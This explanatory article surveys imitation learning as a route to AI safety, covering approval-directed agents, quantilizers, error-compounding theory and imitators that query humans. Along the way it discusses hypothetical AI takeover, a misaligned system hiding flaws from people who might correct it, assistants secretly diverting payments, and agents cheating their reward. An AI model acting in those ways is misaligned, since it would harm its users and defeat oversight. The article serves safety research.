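# Imitating human behavior as a route to safe AI without aligned goals

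## Copying human conduct instead of instilling good goals

Imitation-based approaches to AI safety are meant to make a system's conduct acceptable by tying it to what people do, or would approve of, without first deciding what goals the system should have. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano observed in *Approval directed agents* (published on Arbital, a website that hosted much early writing on AI safety) that people usually start by picturing a machine that pursues goals, then ask how to make those goals agreeable to humans.

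A system might behave well because it has good goals, or because it copies people who behave acceptably. In the second case, its goals, if it has any, matter much less. The two kinds of system are hard to tell apart from their ordinary behavior, but they differ in what happens when the designers make a mistake. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal applies all its ability to pursuing that goal, and has a reason to hide the problem from anyone who might correct it. The hope is that a slightly wrong copy of a person would behave like a slightly odd person. Much of the literature debates whether the argument for this works.

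A company lets an AI assistant handle its email and payments. On a Friday afternoon, a regular supplier writes that its bank details have changed, that an invoice for £40,000 is overdue, and that deliveries will stop on Monday unless the company pays today. The company wants to pay its suppliers, avoid fraud, keep honest books, and do many other things that nobody has written down, but it can only measure something like the share of invoices settled on time. That share is a proxy reward, a score that the designers train or ask the system to raise and that only roughly matches what they want. An assistant that maximizes it pays at once. A cleverer one might raise the score in stranger ways, such as persuading suppliers to reissue late invoices with new dates.

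An assistant built by imitation does what the company's accounts clerk would do, which is most likely to call the supplier on the number already on file. If the clerk skips the call and pays one time in twenty, an accurate imitation does too. An approval-directed assistant estimates how the finance director would rate each possible action if she considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. The director doesn't need to see the email. A quantilizer ranks the things a clerk might do by the on-time score and picks at random from, for example, the top tenth. Paying at once gets the best score and makes up half of that top tenth, so the quantilizer pays the possible fraudster half the time. This is still less risky than the maximizer, which always pays, and the quantilizer will hardly ever do anything that no clerk would think of.

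### Policies, and the distance between them

The clerk's habits amount to a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For emails like Friday's, her policy gives a 95% probability to ringing first and 5% to paying without ringing. She is the demonstrator, the person whose actions the system copies. The system is an imitator, trained to act with the same probabilities as she does. All the method's difficulties arise because the imitator must also supply probabilities for emails the clerk never saw.

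To say how close the copy is, researchers mostly use the KL divergence. For two policies $P$ and $Q$ facing the same situation, it is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is the average of $\log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$ over actions $a$ sampled from $P$. It is zero when the two policies agree, and large when $P$ often takes actions that are very unlikely under $Q$.

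The divergence between two policies depends on the order in which they are compared. Suppose the clerk approves a payment above her limit once in a thousand cases, and a bad copy of her does so in half of them. With the copy first, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.999), or about 2.76. With the clerk first, it is 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.5) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.5), or about 0.69, which is a quarter as large.

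The order matters in practice because ordinary imitation training lowers the divergence with the human first, as a participant in *Just Imitate Humans?*, a 2019 discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out. The training data consist of human actions, and the imitator improves by giving those actions more probability. Training therefore heavily penalizes an imitator that rules out something people do, but only lightly penalizes one that gives a small probability to something people never do. If the assistant gives a 1% chance to an act the clerk would never commit, the divergence with the clerk first is about 0.01, while with the assistant first it is infinite. An assistant that takes that 1% chance in each of several hundred decisions a day will commit the act several times a day on average.

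### Why a good imitator should not take over the world

Cohen and Hutter (2025) make the plainest case for safety in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, an article in *AI Magazine*. They consider one outcome, in which a sufficiently advanced supervised learner trained to imitate humans gains total control over humanity, leaving everyone defenseless, and then causes or allows human extinction. They argue that this outcome is unlikely.

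1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. If some humans did, very few of them would accept human extinction.
3. So an imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation on both counts, and easy to tell from any real person.
4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate well.
5. So it will probably not do this.

Much of the appeal of imitation is that more training makes an imitator harder to distinguish from a human, a target Cohen and Hutter call "fundamentally existentially safe". A reward-maximizer instead gets better at raising its score, by both intended and unintended means. Cohen and Hutter also argue that anyone who predicts catastrophe from an imitator should have to explain, with every step plausible, how heavy optimization toward human-likeness produces something so unlike a human.

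The historical premise is weaker than it sounds, because although nobody has gained total control over humanity, quite a few people have sought as much of it as they could get. The main reason they fell short is surely that they weren't able to go further, so history doesn't show what a person would do with much greater powers. A defender can reply that an accurate imitator also copies this inability, and Cohen and Hutter rely on this at one point. They consider an imitator that is continuing a story about a superintelligence conquering the world. The human author it imitates does not know how to conquer the world, so the story will contain no plan that would work in reality.

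That reply seems right, but it changes the kind of safety that imitation provides. The imitator is then harmless partly because it shares human inclinations and partly because it is no more capable than a human. The second reason weakens once someone runs the copy a thousand times faster than a person thinks, or runs a million copies together. No one has demonstrations of how a human behaves with a million tireless duplicates.

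Even if an imitator's conduct is easy to distinguish from a human's, the difference may appear too late, such as on the day it seizes power. The argument needs the difference to appear earlier, as prediction errors during training, so that training removes it. Cohen and Hutter spend most of the paper on six published accounts of how this could fail, usually because some part of the imitator acquires its own goals, and they reject all six.

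Even if the argument succeeds completely, it covers only takeover and extinction, and the company with the email assistant has more immediate worries. Clerks sometimes steal, cover up mistakes and favor their friends, and an AI that imitates them copies these faults along with their virtues unless someone chooses the demonstrators carefully. An assistant that secretly diverted a payment would be accurately imitating some clerk, and the argument doesn't rule this out. If one clerk in a thousand steals, and a hundred thousand companies each use a perfect imitation of clerks in general, the expected number of assistants that steal is a hundred.

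The argument is also limited to the "advanced" case, so it doesn't cover imperfect imitators. A real imitator learns from a finite number of the clerk's decisions, and a small mistake can put it in a situation she never faced, where it has no decision of hers to copy.

The safety argument for imitation applies to a model that only predicts, and it does not automatically carry over once developers train that model further. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading language models of the time as agents trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by reward, with a KL penalty that keeps them close to a "base policy" which only predicts. If the reward differs from what the designers truly want, even rarely, the results can be very bad, and the paper shows that the penalty does not always prevent this. Cohen and Hutter likewise distinguish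 imitators from long-term planners, which are "trained to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible", and they want regulators to restrict the planners without placing the same burdens on imitators.

### From approval to quantilizers to "just imitate humans"

The idea of making AI safe without giving it good goals developed in the 2010s, largely in Christiano's essays. *Approval directed agents* describes an overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur, who chooses each action by the rating he expects Hugh would give it after long thought. Christiano favored the scheme because of how it fails. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does sloppy work rather than determinedly pursuing a distorted version of Hugh's values. Hugh will soon notice the sloppy work unless, Christiano adds, he approved of hiding it.

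A companion essay on Arbital grouped approval-directed agents, imitators and a third kind of system, one that learns the user's narrow short-term preferences, as "act-based agents". All three choose each step by what the user would do, approve of or prefer, rather than by a goal for how the world should end up. Christiano argued that such systems can tolerate errors in their model of the user, because even a crude model is enough to predict that the user would not kill himself, would not approve of being killed, and would not prefer it. He thought a system that started with any of a wide range of good-enough behaviors, such as asking the user what to do and not manipulating the answer, would end up at the correct behavior. He acknowledged that such systems "only have as much foresight as the user". For them to act wisely, the user has to be wise and must not fall too far behind the machine's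 abilities, presumably with help from other machines.

According to Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, objected that a system that predicts humans might conclude that people take whatever action maximizes expected utility, define "utility" slightly wrongly, and then kill its users because that action ranks highest under its formula. Christiano thought this would be a comically bad prediction, and that a competent predictor would notice the mistake or at least be unsure. Ryan Carey's comment on the same page is probably more useful. He argued that Christiano's optimism looks reasonable for a system that samples from the actions people take, because actions near the good ones in that distribution may also be good. A system that searches for the single best-scoring action lacks this protection, because the search will find the extreme case where the score is most wrong.

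Quantilizers are based on that difference. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted the idea in September 2015, according to the dates in LessWrong's *Quantilization* entry, and MIRI announced her paper that November. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes an agent based on human actions as "a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer". The score steers the agent toward useful results, including some that a digitized human would not have found, while the human distribution steers it away from bizarre ones. The LessWrong entry, last edited in 2024, still calls quantilization more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

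*Just Imitate Humans?* asked in 2019 whether imitation alone would be enough. It proposed putting a group of cooperative people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and files, and learning the group's policy from what they type. Once the copy was good enough, learning would stop and many copies would run at high speed. The hope was that these copies might prevent anyone from building an unfriendly AI, perhaps by forming a "singleton", a single agency in overall charge of the world. This is hard to reconcile with the later argument that imitators are safe because humans never gain that sort of control. An imitator capable of policing the world's AI projects would be doing something no demonstrator has done.

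The replies raised most of the objections that people still raise. Some participants doubted that humans, and hence copies of them, are safe in extreme or unfamiliar circumstances. The machine learning researcher David Krueger, who had published a warning about imitation earlier that year, feared that a neural network might learn powerful planning before it learned how limited and lazy human planning is. The longest exchange was about timing, and neither side had measurements. One participant argued that a safe imitator is much harder to build than a dangerous general AI, because it has to get human values and reasoning right and will also spend effort on irrelevant quirks, whereas an AI that means to kill everyone needs only a rough understanding of people. The dangerous system would then arrive first, and the imitator's safety would help nobody. The proposer answered that taking over the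 world also requires a good model of how people think strategically, and that an imitator need only model people in the situations it will meet.

Interest has picked up again since 2025, though the participants still disagree widely. Cole Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) builds an alignment plan on faithful imitation of a particular person. He says the biggest obstacle is isolating the model's task from the outside world, so that it predicts only the person and not their surroundings. Steven Byrnes, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), rejects the training methods that Christiano proposed but wants to keep the intuition about approval. He takes human pride as evidence that it can work. Someone who admires an honest friend will often refuse to deceive that friend, even to win their praise, because they imagine the friend disapproving of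 the plan while they are still considering it. Byrnes says he does not know how to turn this into a safe AI.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is less optimistic about methods that make a system optimize less strongly. It predicts that they would reduce performance too much because they limit all planning and execution. It is more favorable toward training a system to optimize only over a short horizon, while relying on an overseer's approval to account for longer-term consequences. It cites experiments in which this training kept language-model agents from learning multi-step ways to cheat their reward.

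## How an imitator's errors build up over a task

Behavior cloning, the simplest way to build an imitator, treats copying a person as an ordinary prediction problem. To imitate the accounts clerk, the company records what she sees and does for a few months. An engineer splits the record into pairs, each with a situation (the open email, the ledger, the supplier's file) and the action she took. A learning algorithm adjusts a model to give a high probability to her action in each recorded situation. Then the company connects the model to the mailbox, and at every step the model samples an action from its probabilities.

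Up to that last step, the same procedure would train a spam filter. The emails a spam filter meets in use look like the ones in its training data, because its verdict on one email doesn't affect which email arrives next. The assistant's actions, however, affect what it sees next. If it pays the invoice with the changed bank details on Friday, then on Monday it may face a second, larger invoice from the same fraudster, a query from the real supplier and a ledger that doesn't balance. The clerk nearly always rings before paying, so her record contains few or no examples of such a Monday.

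Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this feedback makes errors compound, and that the guarantee for an imitator worsens with the square of the number of steps $T$ in the task (the horizon).

### Where the square comes from

We score a task of $T$ steps by the number of steps that go wrong, so the score is at most $T$. For simplicity, suppose the clerk always does the same thing in the same situation. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the imitator chooses differently from her at step $t$, measured on the situations she herself reaches. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these probabilities over the task, so that $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_T = T\varepsilon$.

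Now let the clerk and the imitator start the same task side by side. As long as the imitator has made every choice she made, it is in a situation that she has reached too, and $\varepsilon_t$ correctly describes its chance of slipping. So the chance that its first slip comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After the slip, the training error gives no information about what the imitator will do. Assume the worst, which is that step $t$ and all the steps after it go wrong. The expected extra cost is then at most

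$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ counts the chances to slip, and the other counts the steps that a slip can spoil.

If $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $T = 100$ and the slip rate is the same at every step, about 9.5% of tasks contain a slip, which falls on average about halfway through. The expected number of spoiled steps is about 5 if the imitator never recovers, and 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 if it always returns to the clerk's track by the next step. For a task of 1,000 steps, the expected number is about 368 with no recovery and 1 with immediate recovery.

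The formula's ceiling for the 100-step task is 10, twice the figure of 5, because errors that average 0.001 per step can be concentrated early in the task. An imitator that gets the first step wrong one time in ten, but would match the clerk at every later step after a correct first step, has the same average and spoils 10 steps in expectation. The bound is therefore tight, as *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out, meaning that the expected number of spoiled steps does grow this fast on some problems.

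Most real tasks fall somewhere between instant recovery and no recovery. Ross and colleagues measure this with $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. A payment that the bank will reverse has a small $u$, while a payment that nobody can get back may have a $u$ close to $T$, the length of the task. The extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, which is linear in $T$ when $u$ is small. However, $\varepsilon$ in this second formula is the error rate in the situations that the imitator reaches, and behavior cloning doesn't measure that rate or train the imitator to reduce it.

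### Asking the demonstrator about the imitator's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to reduce that second error rate. Its simplest form works as follows.

1. Train an imitator on the demonstrator's record.
2. Let the imitator do the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what she would have done in each of them.
4. Add her answers to the data, retrain on all of it, and go back to step 2.

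After some number of rounds, the designer keeps whichever version does best on fresh trials.

One test of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off the edge. A human expert provided the steering. With behavior cloning, more laps of human driving brought no improvement, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of roughly 1,000 data points each. In Super Mario Bros., where a planning program served as the demonstrator, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The program always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its data included no examples of what to do when pressed against one. Mario also got stuck in DAgger's early rounds, and those rounds supplied the missing examples.

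This matches the theory. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, at least one version of the imitator has an error rate, in the situations it gets itself into, close to the lowest that any single policy could achieve across all the data. That helps only if some available policy can copy the demonstrator well in all those situations, including the strange ones.

Someone also has to let a half-trained imitator make its mistakes. This costs nothing with a kart in a video game. With an assistant that holds the company's bank login, either it sends some bad payments or somebody builds a convincing fake bank. (Imitators that decide for themselves when to query the demonstrator are a way to avoid part of this cost.)

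### When the horizon drops out

For over a decade, researchers usually held that behavior cloning's error can grow with the square of the task's length, and that interactive methods such as DAgger avoid this. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) argues that the gap between the two approaches is smaller than people thought and depends heavily on the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

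The older analysis charged the imitator 1 for each mismatch with the demonstrator and 0 for each match. The logarithmic loss charges it $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the action that the demonstrator took. Added up over a task, these charges equal the logarithm of one over the probability that the imitator gives to the demonstrator's entire sequence of choices. Training on this loss therefore fits whole tasks, where counting mismatches fits separate steps. For a deterministic demonstrator, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the imitator's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

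$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded tasks, $R$ is the largest total reward a task can bring, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the learner chooses among. $T$ doesn't appear. With a million candidate policies, $\delta = 0.05$ and 14,000 recorded tasks, the shortfall is at most about 1% of $R$, whether a task has ten steps or ten thousand. (A million candidates is tiny by the standards of neural networks, so the figure is only for illustration.)

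This result is consistent with the $T^2\varepsilon$ example. That bound starts from an average error per step and assumes the errors fall where they do the most damage. The new proof instead bounds the chance that the imitator departs from the demonstrator anywhere in the task. Until the first departure the two are in identical situations, so this chance is the same whether it is measured over the demonstrator's runs or the imitator's. The proof therefore doesn't have to account for the shift into unfamiliar situations, which caused the $T^2$ growth in the earlier example. A task that contains a departure loses at most $R$.

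The conditions matter a good deal:

- The total reward $R$ has to stay fixed as tasks get longer. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$, which is still better than $T^2$.
- The set of policies must not grow with the horizon. This usually holds when one network, with one set of parameters, handles every step.
- The set must contain the demonstrator's own policy.
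- The demonstrator must be deterministic. With a demonstrator who acts partly at random, the error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and when every step earns reward the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$ after all. No method escapes this in the worst case, including methods that query the demonstrator.

In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. In simplified tests on text generation, the shortfall was also mostly independent of length, but the pattern was less clear.

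Language models fit the first half of this picture well, since developers train them with the logarithmic loss and one set of parameters for every word, but human demonstrators fit the second half badly. The clerk remembers a phone call from last week that left no trace in the mailbox, so no policy that reads only the mailbox can match hers. She also pays without ringing one time in twenty, for no reason anyone can find. Foster and colleagues expect behavior cloning to be unstable in practice, and think the assumptions in existing theory are too coarse to explain why.

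### Steering angles and other continuous actions

All of this also relies on the imitator matching an action exactly, at least most of the time. An assistant choosing between ringing and paying can do that, but a robot arm choosing an angle will always be off by a fraction of a degree. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the number of steps in the task. If a deviation grew by 10% per step, for example, it would be nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

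In this setting, the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic, and the system is exponentially stable, meaning that the effect of a nudge dies away exponentially fast, both under the demonstrator's control and with no control at all. Even so, on some problems of this kind, every smooth and deterministic imitator that learns only from demonstrations makes exponentially larger errors in use than on the demonstrator's own situations, whatever the learning algorithm.

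The proof describes two possible worlds, each with its own physics and its own demonstrator, and the learner has too little data to tell which one it is in. Each demonstrator keeps its own world stable but would fail to stabilize the other. An imitator that did nothing would be safe in both worlds but would copy the demonstrator poorly, while any imitator that copies closely enough makes one of the two worlds unstable. In a simulation of this hard case, doing nothing and sending random commands both performed worse than the learned policies at first but better than all of them by the end.

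An imitator can get around this result by being non-smooth, using memory, or varying its randomness with the situation. Plain behavior cloning also works if the demonstrations are varied enough to cover states near the usual path. But if the system itself is unstable, so that small deviations grow unless corrected, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can avoid exponential error in the worst case.

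Roboticists were already using one of these escapes. In action chunking, the policy predicts a short sequence of actions and the robot carries out several of them before it looks again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that long enough chunks keep errors from compounding exponentially when the system is stable by itself. On their account, a slightly wrong imitator amplifies its error by correcting frequently, so looking less often gives the system time to settle. When the system is not stable by itself, they add random noise to the demonstrator's actions while recording. The demonstrations then show recoveries from small deviations, without the repeated queries to the demonstrator that DAgger requires.

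Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested whether this explains why chunking helps in practice and concluded that it mostly doesn't. They argue instead that chunking helps make up for the robot's lack of memory. A person teaching a robot pauses, retries and keeps count, while a typical robot policy sees only the last one or two camera frames. A robot that copies a pause from two frames can't tell how long it has been pausing, so it may hover over a table leg indefinitely, repeating a humanlike approach without ever picking the leg up. With chunking, the robot keeps carrying out its planned actions through the point where the frames are ambiguous.

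In experiments on four simulated tasks, policies trained on human demonstrations did best when they executed several actions between observations (chunking), while policies trained on scripted demonstrators that used no memory beyond what the policy could see did best when they observed after every action. Adding human-like pauses and retries to the script for a furniture-assembly task restored the benefit of chunking. On the same task, three rounds of DAgger-style corrections, which ought to remove compounding errors, barely changed the best chunk length, but longer memory did change it. With 1,000 demonstrations, a policy that saw 12 to 20 frames and observed often succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy.

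Compounding still mattered when data was scarce. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy trained on the memoryless script did best with chunks of four actions. The direct comparison between the two explanations also comes from a single simulated task, and Zhang and colleagues had found chunking useful on another task with a memoryless demonstrator. Zeng and colleagues suggest that too little data, or filtering out that demonstrator's failed attempts, could explain the conflict. Chunking may also have a third benefit. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports that on one set of robot tasks, policies that act on an older observation do as well as chunking. On another set, matching chunking requires an ensemble of policies with different delays. The paper conjectures that chunking works partly by averaging over several predictors.

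### Wrong cues and weaker imitators

An imitator can also go wrong without its errors building up, by learning to predict the demonstrator from the wrong evidence. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described this in 2019 as causal confusion. In their example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. An imitator that sees the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light alone. When it drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. An imitator that couldn't see the dashboard would have had to watch the road, and would have driven better.

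More of the same demonstrations won't fix this, because the light predicts braking very well in all of them. Having the demonstrator label the imitator's own driving would help, since the labels would include moments when the light is off and the demonstrator says to brake. According to Zeng and colleagues, most robot imitators are given so few frames because policies with longer histories tend to develop causal confusion. Shortening the history to avoid a misleading cue also removes the information that explains why the demonstrator is waiting.

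The other problem arises when the imitator is less able than the person it copies. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a human teaching a robot to stack blocks. The human succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over in a way nearly indistinguishable from the human's. Under many natural definitions of imitation, the robot should knock the blocks over every time, because the human fails 5% of the time but never stacks that slowly.

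The KL divergence with the robot's behavior placed first is also lower for a robot that always fails than for one that sometimes stacks slowly. Always failing scores $\ln(1/0.05)$, or about 3. The user wants slow success, but no demonstration contains it, so a robot that ever stacks slowly scores infinity. With the human's behavior first, the divergence is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot can never produce a three-second success, so that measure can't rank the robot's options.

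Christiano's robot is harmless, but a worse outcome seems likely when an imitator copies one step at a time and the demonstrator's early steps make sense only because of what she can do later. A strong chess player sacrifices a piece because she has seen the attack that follows. A weaker imitator can learn to make the same sacrifice in similar positions, then fail to find the attack. An assistant might likewise copy the clerk's first step in correcting the ledger, reversing a month of entries, and then be unable to re-enter them properly. Each early action looks just like the demonstrator's, so checking actions one at a time would reveal nothing wrong until the harm was done.

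Christiano concludes that imitation doesn't guarantee that the system "won't do anything I wouldn't do", because the outcome depends on how the system approximates behavior it can't match exactly. He thinks the most sensible fallback is for the system to maximize something, such as a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behavior. He acknowledges that this brings back some of the problems imitation was meant to avoid.

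### Language models that continue from their own mistakes

For a language model, the situation at each step is the text so far, and much of that text is the model's own earlier output. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when that output contains errors. They gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to common five-letter words. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors.

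The error rate per turn rose as the task went on. Had it stayed constant, a model with 99% accuracy would have had even odds of completing about 69 turns without an error, and one with 99.9% accuracy about 693. To find out why the rate rose, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models still did somewhat worse than at the start, because the text was longer. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Scaling up to models of over 200 billion parameters nearly removed the effect of length, but not the effect of past mistakes.

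Their explanation is that training a model to predict text makes it likely to continue in the manner of what came before. The kart at the edge of the track fails for a different reason, which is that its situation is unfamiliar. A page of sloppy arithmetic is familiar from human writing, where more sloppy arithmetic usually follows, so a faithful imitator is likely to produce more too. A small deception in a transcript might make another more likely in the same way, though the running-total experiment doesn't test that.

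Reasoning models, which developers have trained by reward to write out their thinking before answering, gave a different result. Qwen3 models in thinking mode kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reward training may make a model aim more at getting the answer right and less at continuing the text, or it may help that the context no longer includes the thinking from earlier turns. The models' written reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. For ordinary models, deleting the history also helped, but asking the model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem. If the first reason is the main one, reasoning models avoid the problem mainly because they imitate less, and reward training causes drift of its own.

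Later work suggests that the fix is partial. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 8 reasoning tasks and found that performance dropped by 10–20% when the context contained failed attempts. The new errors resembled the old ones in structure. Neither outside feedback nor successful self-checking eliminated the effect, which the paper describes as a persistent failure in current reasoning architectures. The two findings may be compatible, because a model keeping a running total can ignore its old answers and recompute the sum from the list of words, while a model asked to improve on a failed proof has to read it.

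Being good at a problem doesn't reliably protect a model from the effects of earlier mistakes either. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared models' accuracy on the same problems with and without earlier mistakes in the conversation. Accuracy without the mistakes hardly predicted accuracy after two wrong answers for GPT-4.1 (a correlation of 0.13), but predicted it fairly well for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73). Earlier mistakes also affect agents that call software tools. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which studies small models that repeat a call they have just seen fail, cites earlier work showing that a retry goes wrong more often when the failed attempt is still in view. The paper's remedy is to block the model from producing the exact string of the failed call again.

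An alternative is to train a model on examples of mistakes followed by corrections. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) inserted artificial errors into worked solutions and taught models to repair them. The models learned to repair the artificial errors reliably but not their own, even though the artificial ones covered the same overall range. As with the kart, practice helps when it covers the mistakes the imitator itself makes, in the places where it makes them.

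### What an average leaves out

In these experiments, drift mostly makes the imitator clumsy. Mario gets stuck against a wall, the robot hovers over the table leg, and the running total comes out wrong. None of the experiments shows an imitator drifting into competent harm, which fits the hope that a failed copy of a person would be merely odd. But the bounds would not reveal such drift, because they all limit an average loss.

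In the 100-step example where the imitator recovers at once, the average was 0.1 spoiled steps per task. An imitator that does 999 tasks perfectly and gets every step of the thousandth wrong has the same average. The bounds also limit how much any one step can count. Ross and colleagues give each step a penalty of at most 1, so a misfiled receipt and an emptied bank account can count the same. Zhang and colleagues also cap the deviation they measure at each step, because in rare runs it may otherwise grow without limit.

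Foster and colleagues' bound accounts for disasters only through $R$. Suppose an ordinary task is worth £100 and the assistant's worst possible act would cost £10 million, so $R$ is about 10 million. With the same million candidate policies as before, guaranteeing an expected shortfall below £1 per task would take about 1.4 billion recorded tasks. The true shortfall may be far smaller, but the theorem can't establish that. Testing also requires a lot of data, since it takes about three million trials in which an act never occurs to be 95% confident that it happens less than once in a million trials.

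More training on demonstrations does little to remove such an act, because training barely penalizes the imitator for giving a small probability to something the clerk would never do. Cohen and Hutter assume that an advanced imitator will probably imitate well, but these results can therefore support that assumption only on average.

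## Imitators that ask the human when unsure

Behavior cloning always produces an action, even in a situation the clerk never faced. An assistant could instead ask her what to do. DAgger also collects answers from the demonstrator, but only after the imitator has acted and made its mistakes. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) describe an imitator that asks before it acts. They also go beyond average loss and limit how likely the imitator is to cause any particular event.

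### How the imitator decides whether to ask

The imitator starts with a countable, possibly infinite, list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Each model is a policy that assigns a probability to each action based on everything that has happened so far. Each model also has a prior weight, and the weights add up to 1. The list could, for example, contain every computer program that computes a policy, with more weight on shorter programs.

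1. It multiplies each model's prior weight by the probabilities the model gave to the demonstrator's own past choices, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Actions that the imitator chose by itself don't count as evidence.
2. It ranks the models by these new weights (the posterior) and keeps each model whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
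3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any retained model gives it.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, it asks the demonstrator and takes the action she picks.

If $\Pi_\alpha$ is the retained set, the probability of asking is therefore

$$\theta = 1 - \sum_a \min_{\pi \in \Pi_\alpha} \pi(a).$$

Suppose three models of the clerk have weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The second model's share is 0.09/0.99, or about 0.09, so the imitator keeps it. The third model's share is only 0.01, so the imitator drops it. For Friday's email, the first model assigns probability 0.7 to ringing the supplier and 0.3 to paying at once, and the second assigns 0.5 to each. The imitator then rings with probability 0.5, pays with probability 0.3, and asks the clerk with probability 0.2. If $\alpha$ were 0.005, it would keep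 the third model too. If that model predicts that the clerk always rings, the imitator never pays without asking, and it asks half the time.

Suppose the first model is exactly right. The clerk answers questions in her usual way, so the company pays without ringing 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 36% of the time, compared with 30% if she did all the work herself. This is the worst case for a single step. As long as the true policy is in the retained set, the imitator by itself never gives an action more probability than she would, and asking adds at most $\theta$ times her probability. Unlike ordinary imitation training, this method therefore guarantees that the total for any action is at most $(1+\theta)$ times hers, and that an act she would never commit has probability zero.

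### Guarantees in a world that never resets

Earlier theory assumed that the imitator gets many attempts at the same task. The kart in the racing game returns to the start of the track, so one bad lap doesn't affect the next, and what the imitator learns in early laps applies to later ones. Mathematically, the attempts are independent draws from the same distribution, even though the steps within an attempt are not. Cohen and colleagues compare this to a driver who gets a new car after every crash. They contrast it with a sales representative who emails potential clients. The representative can't restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulation could anticipate everything that clients will want.

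Without resets, an early mistake can change everything that follows, so an imitator that becomes accurate only eventually may become accurate too late. Asking the demonstrator when unsure addresses this early risk. A new imitator's candidate models assign very different probabilities to the demonstrator's actions, so it asks most of the time and the demonstrator chooses most of the early actions.

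Let $w$ be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy, $|A|$ the number of possible actions, and $\theta_t$ the probability of asking at step $t$. The first theorem limits the asking:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \le s, \qquad s = |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

The probability of asking, $\theta_t$, therefore goes to zero "in mean cube", meaning that its cubes have a finite expected sum over all time. The imitator may still never stop asking. If $\theta_t$ fell as $1/\sqrt{t}$, which the theorem allows, then after a million steps the imitator would be asking once every thousand steps and would have asked about 2,000 times. The bound is on cubes because the imitator learns about the demonstrator only when it asks, which adds a factor of $\theta_t$ to a bound on squared errors.

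The second theorem states that the true policy stays in the retained set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, which is 99% if $w$ is one in a million and $\alpha$ is one in a hundred million. If it does stay, the imitator's own action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's in mean cube. The KL divergence over the first $t$ steps, with the imitator placed first, grows no faster than $t^{2/3}$, so the average per step goes to zero. Ordinary training does not control the KL divergence in this order.

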